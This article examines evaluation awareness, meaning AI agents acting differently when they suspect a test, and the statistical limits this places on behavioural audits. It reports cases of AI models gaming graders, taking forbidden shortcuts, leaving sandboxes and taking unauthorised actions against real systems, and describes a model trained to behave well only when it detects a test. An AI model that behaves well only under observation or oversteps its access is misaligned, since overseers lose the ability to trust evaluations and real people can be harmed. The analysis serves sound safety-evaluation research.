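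The auditor could answer the question with randomised interventions, such as cancelling the agent's action at a random 10% of steps. At those steps, the next state is *ax* plus noise, so the auditor can estimate *a* directly. If *a* is 1.2 and the noise has variance 1, about 1,400 steps are enough to put the estimate three standard errors above 1. The weak probing signal described earlier needed about 11,000 steps, but it raised the state's variance by only 1%, compared with about 19% for the cancellations.

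None of these tests identifies an agent's reward or beliefs without further assumptions. For example, an agent that changes its answer when the evidence is reversed may be aiming for accuracy, or for a high score from a grader it expects to use the new data.

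## What do tests show if the agent can tell it is being tested?

An agent may act differently when something in its input suggests it is being tested. If it does, test results show only how it behaves when it sees such signs, and more tests with the same signs will not show what it does without them.

Suppose the main example has a = 1.2 and b = 1, and the agent uses u = −0.7x when it sees a sign that it is being tested and u = −0.4x when it doesn't. If every test contains the sign, the auditor will predict that half of each deviation carries over to the next step, but in ordinary use 80% will. Adding a probing signal to the actions would identify a and b but not the gain the agent uses without the sign, because the data include no cases where the sign is absent.

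Researchers call an agent's recognition of tests *evaluation awareness*. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes it from *evaluation invariance*, which means behaving the same way whether or not the agent believes it is being tested. An agent can recognise every test and still be invariant, in which case its awareness does not distort the results.

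### The alignment verifiability argument

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as a question of identifiability. An *evaluation regime* is a test procedure that can produce only a finite set of interactions. An *alignment hypothesis* specifies how the agent would act in every possible interaction, including those that no test produces, and it is *verifiable* if it can be identified from the test results. The agent is *evaluation-aware* if its actions depend on any information correlated with the regime, such as the style of the prompts. It can be evaluation-aware without thinking that it is being tested.

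The theorem has three assumptions:

- The auditor sees behaviour only in the finite set of interactions that the tests produce.
- The possible hypotheses include agents whose actions depend on signs of a test.
- Two of the hypotheses agree in every test interaction, whatever signs the agent sees there, but differ elsewhere.

These two hypotheses are observationally equivalent in the tests, so no way of scoring the results can tell them apart.

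Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with agents that cross a grid containing deadly lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails around the bridge, but only half of the layouts in deployment (ordinary use) do. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another relies on the guardrails to navigate and fails without them. A third has the goal of saving steps, so it takes the safe path when it detects many guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. The tests cannot distinguish the three, although a developer would need to repair the last two differently. A few test layouts without guardrails would expose both faulty agents.

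The theorem's third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Any finite set of tests cannot distinguish between some hypotheses, even if the agent cannot recognise a test. Evaluation awareness makes this problem worse because an auditor can no longer cover ordinary use by copying ordinary tasks into the tests.

The definition of verifiability is also stricter than an auditor needs. If two harmless agents differ only in how they would greet an unusual user, neither is verifiable. The auditor only needs to know whether every hypothesis that fits the results would lead to acceptable behaviour in deployment.

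To show that a language model can have a policy of this kind, Santos-Grueiro trained a small one, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when its input explicitly indicated a test and to behave differently in other contexts. This experiment does not show that ordinary training produces such policies.

### When recognition is imperfect

The theorem requires the two hypotheses to agree in every test. An agent that sometimes fails to recognise a test will eventually give itself away. Suppose an agent never misbehaves when it thinks it is in a test, misbehaves in 20% of tasks when it doesn't, and mistakes 10% of its ordinary tasks for tests. It therefore misbehaves in 18% of ordinary tasks. What the auditor sees depends on how many tests it recognises:

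| Tests the agent recognises | Misbehaviour in tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | about 30 |
| 90% | 2% | about 150 |
| 99% | 0.2% | about 1,500 |
| 100% | 0% | no number is enough |

More tests of the same kind help in the first three rows, although the measured rate remains too low. If the auditor knows how well the agent recognises tests, they can calculate a limit on the error. For example, an agent might miss 10% of tests and see no sign of a test in 90% of its ordinary tasks. If the tests and ordinary tasks are otherwise alike, any behaviour can be at most 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as common in deployment as in tests.

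If 1,000 tests show no misbehaviour, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate in tests is below about 0.3%. The rate in deployment could be up to nine times as high, which puts its upper limit at about 2.7%. If the agent recognises 99% of tests, the factor is 90 and the limit rises to 27%. If it recognises every test, the results put no limit on the rate in deployment.

Santos-Grueiro derives a related limit for an auditor who considers equal numbers of tests and ordinary tasks. The probability of any behaviour can differ between tests and deployment by at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information, in natural-logarithm units, between what the agent sees and whether it is in a test. If the agent's input contains no clue, I is zero. In the 90% row, I is about 0.37 and the limit is 86 percentage points. If the agent saw the sign in 60% of tests and 40% of ordinary tasks, I would be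 about 0.02 and the limit 20 points.

Good test results are therefore stronger evidence against faults that appear everywhere than against faults that depend on context. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment very unlikely, but for the context-dependent kind it claims only that the expected harm is low. It also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

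### How often current models suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and the figure covers only tests. If the model had the same thought in 96% of its ordinary tasks, the thought would not distinguish tests from deployment and could not explain a difference in behaviour between them. An auditor needs the rates in both tests and deployment to use the calculations above.

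Anthropic published its own assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 when it released the model in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that the model said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic thinks this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, but still rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low.

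A model can comment more often on being tested without having become better at recognising tests. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, made about 30% more such comments than its predecessor. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, attributes the increase mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them.

Anthropic also looked for test awareness that its models do not express. An investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal signs of awareness are connected to a concrete choice. As cheema quotes the results, Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% and AISI's 96% measure different things in different tests, so the gap between them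 is not an estimate of how often suspicion affects behaviour.

### Does suspicion change behaviour?

An auditor has to compare what the model does with and without the suspicion that it is being tested to show that this suspicion changes its behaviour. The judge's score can't show this because it is an opinion about a single transcript. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether awareness makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

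Without this comparison, an improvement in test results has two possible explanations. Pogorelec reports that in tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic may have trained the newer model to respect the limits, or it may be better at recognising this kind of test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic had already disagreed about which of these explained the better behaviour of models newer than Mythos 5.

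*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Some runs included an added sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%.

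This is much better evidence of sensitivity than a count of suspicious remarks, but it comes from one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The sentence may also have hinted that good behaviour was expected. A matching sentence that asked for good behaviour without mentioning a benchmark would help separate the two effects. The runs without the sentence were still tests, and the model may have recognised them as tests, so the 27-point drop does not measure the difference between tests and deployment.

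An agent can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the model in simulated copies of that test. It often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. The model's stated belief in a simulation therefore does not reliably explain its behaviour. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour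 as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

An agent that believes nothing in a test is real may behave worse there than in deployment, so an auditor cannot assume that an agent's knowing it is being tested always makes the results look too good.

### More realistic tests

A realistic test is meant to show what the agent does when it sees no sign of being tested. To simulate realistic deployment, AISI built a tool on top of the auditing program Petri. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated work as research assistants at an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. They also examined whether the models could distinguish tests from deployment and whether they tended to do so.

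Results from peralice suggest why tests should be realistic. On tasks designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, and peralice tentatively thought that Fable exploits weak grading about as often as Opus does.

An auditor who relies on a test being realistic must assume that the agent doesn't notice differences the auditor has missed. One check is to mix equal numbers of test and deployment transcripts and see how often someone can tell which is which. If the best possible guesser, using everything the agent sees, is right 60% of the time, the frequency of any behaviour can differ by at most 20 percentage points between testing and deployment. The agent's own guesses can't establish this limit, because it may respond to clues that it doesn't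 mention or use when asked.

Weak clues also add up during a long task. If each of ten independent clues gives the right answer 60% of the time, a guesser who goes with the majority will be right about 73% of the time, and the possible difference in behaviour rises to 47 percentage points.

The guesser's average accuracy can also be low when the tests miss some kinds of ordinary task. If 20% of ordinary tasks had some feature that no test had, and the rest were indistinguishable from tests, the guesser would be right 60% of the time. The tests would give no direct evidence about behaviour on that 20%.

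### Evidence from ordinary deployment

Records of ordinary use show how the agent behaves when the work is real. To estimate the effect of being tested, the auditor must compare these records with tests of the same tasks. Otherwise, a difference in behaviour could come from differences between the tasks. The auditor must also assume that the agent does not mistake much of its ordinary work for tests, and that reviewers can recognise misbehaviour in the records without an answer key.

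Deployment logs may also not show how an agent acts when it has an opportunity to do something dangerous, since it can do routine work for years without encountering one. A test can create such an opportunity in an afternoon.

An agent may have reason to think it is being tested even when its actions have real consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. These cases show that behaviour in a supposed test can do real harm, but they don't show what the models would have done if their instructions had described the systems as real.

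The same investigation shows how hard it is to search large collections of records. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training, found the same four and no others as severe.

### Evidence from inside the model

Internal measurements can help if they detect recognition that the model doesn't voice, because an auditor can then sort the test runs by whether the model recognised the test. In the example where the agent recognises 90% of tests, 1,000 tests would include about 100 that it fails to recognise, and it would misbehave in about 20 of those. The auditor would see a misbehaviour rate of 20% in the unrecognised tests, compared with 2% over all the tests.

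This works only if the measurement catches nearly every case of recognition and the unrecognised tests are otherwise like the rest. The second condition may well fail. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that clear cases of Mythos Preview voicing awareness of a test appeared mainly in the most extreme scenarios and in those designed to indicate a test. A difference in behaviour between recognised and unrecognised tests could therefore be partly due to how extreme the scenarios were.

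The auditor can avoid that problem by running the same test twice, once normally and once while suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. Anthropic tried this on Mythos Preview. The comparison shows how the model would behave in the same scenario if it were less aware of being tested, but only if the suppressed activity represents recognition and little else. Since any large disturbance may change behaviour, the auditor can suppress unrelated activity equally strongly as a control.

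If the model behaves worse only when the auditor suppresses its recognition of the test, its ordinary test results were probably too favourable. If its behaviour doesn't change, the model may act the same whether or not it recognises a test, or it may still recognise this one in a way the auditor failed to suppress.
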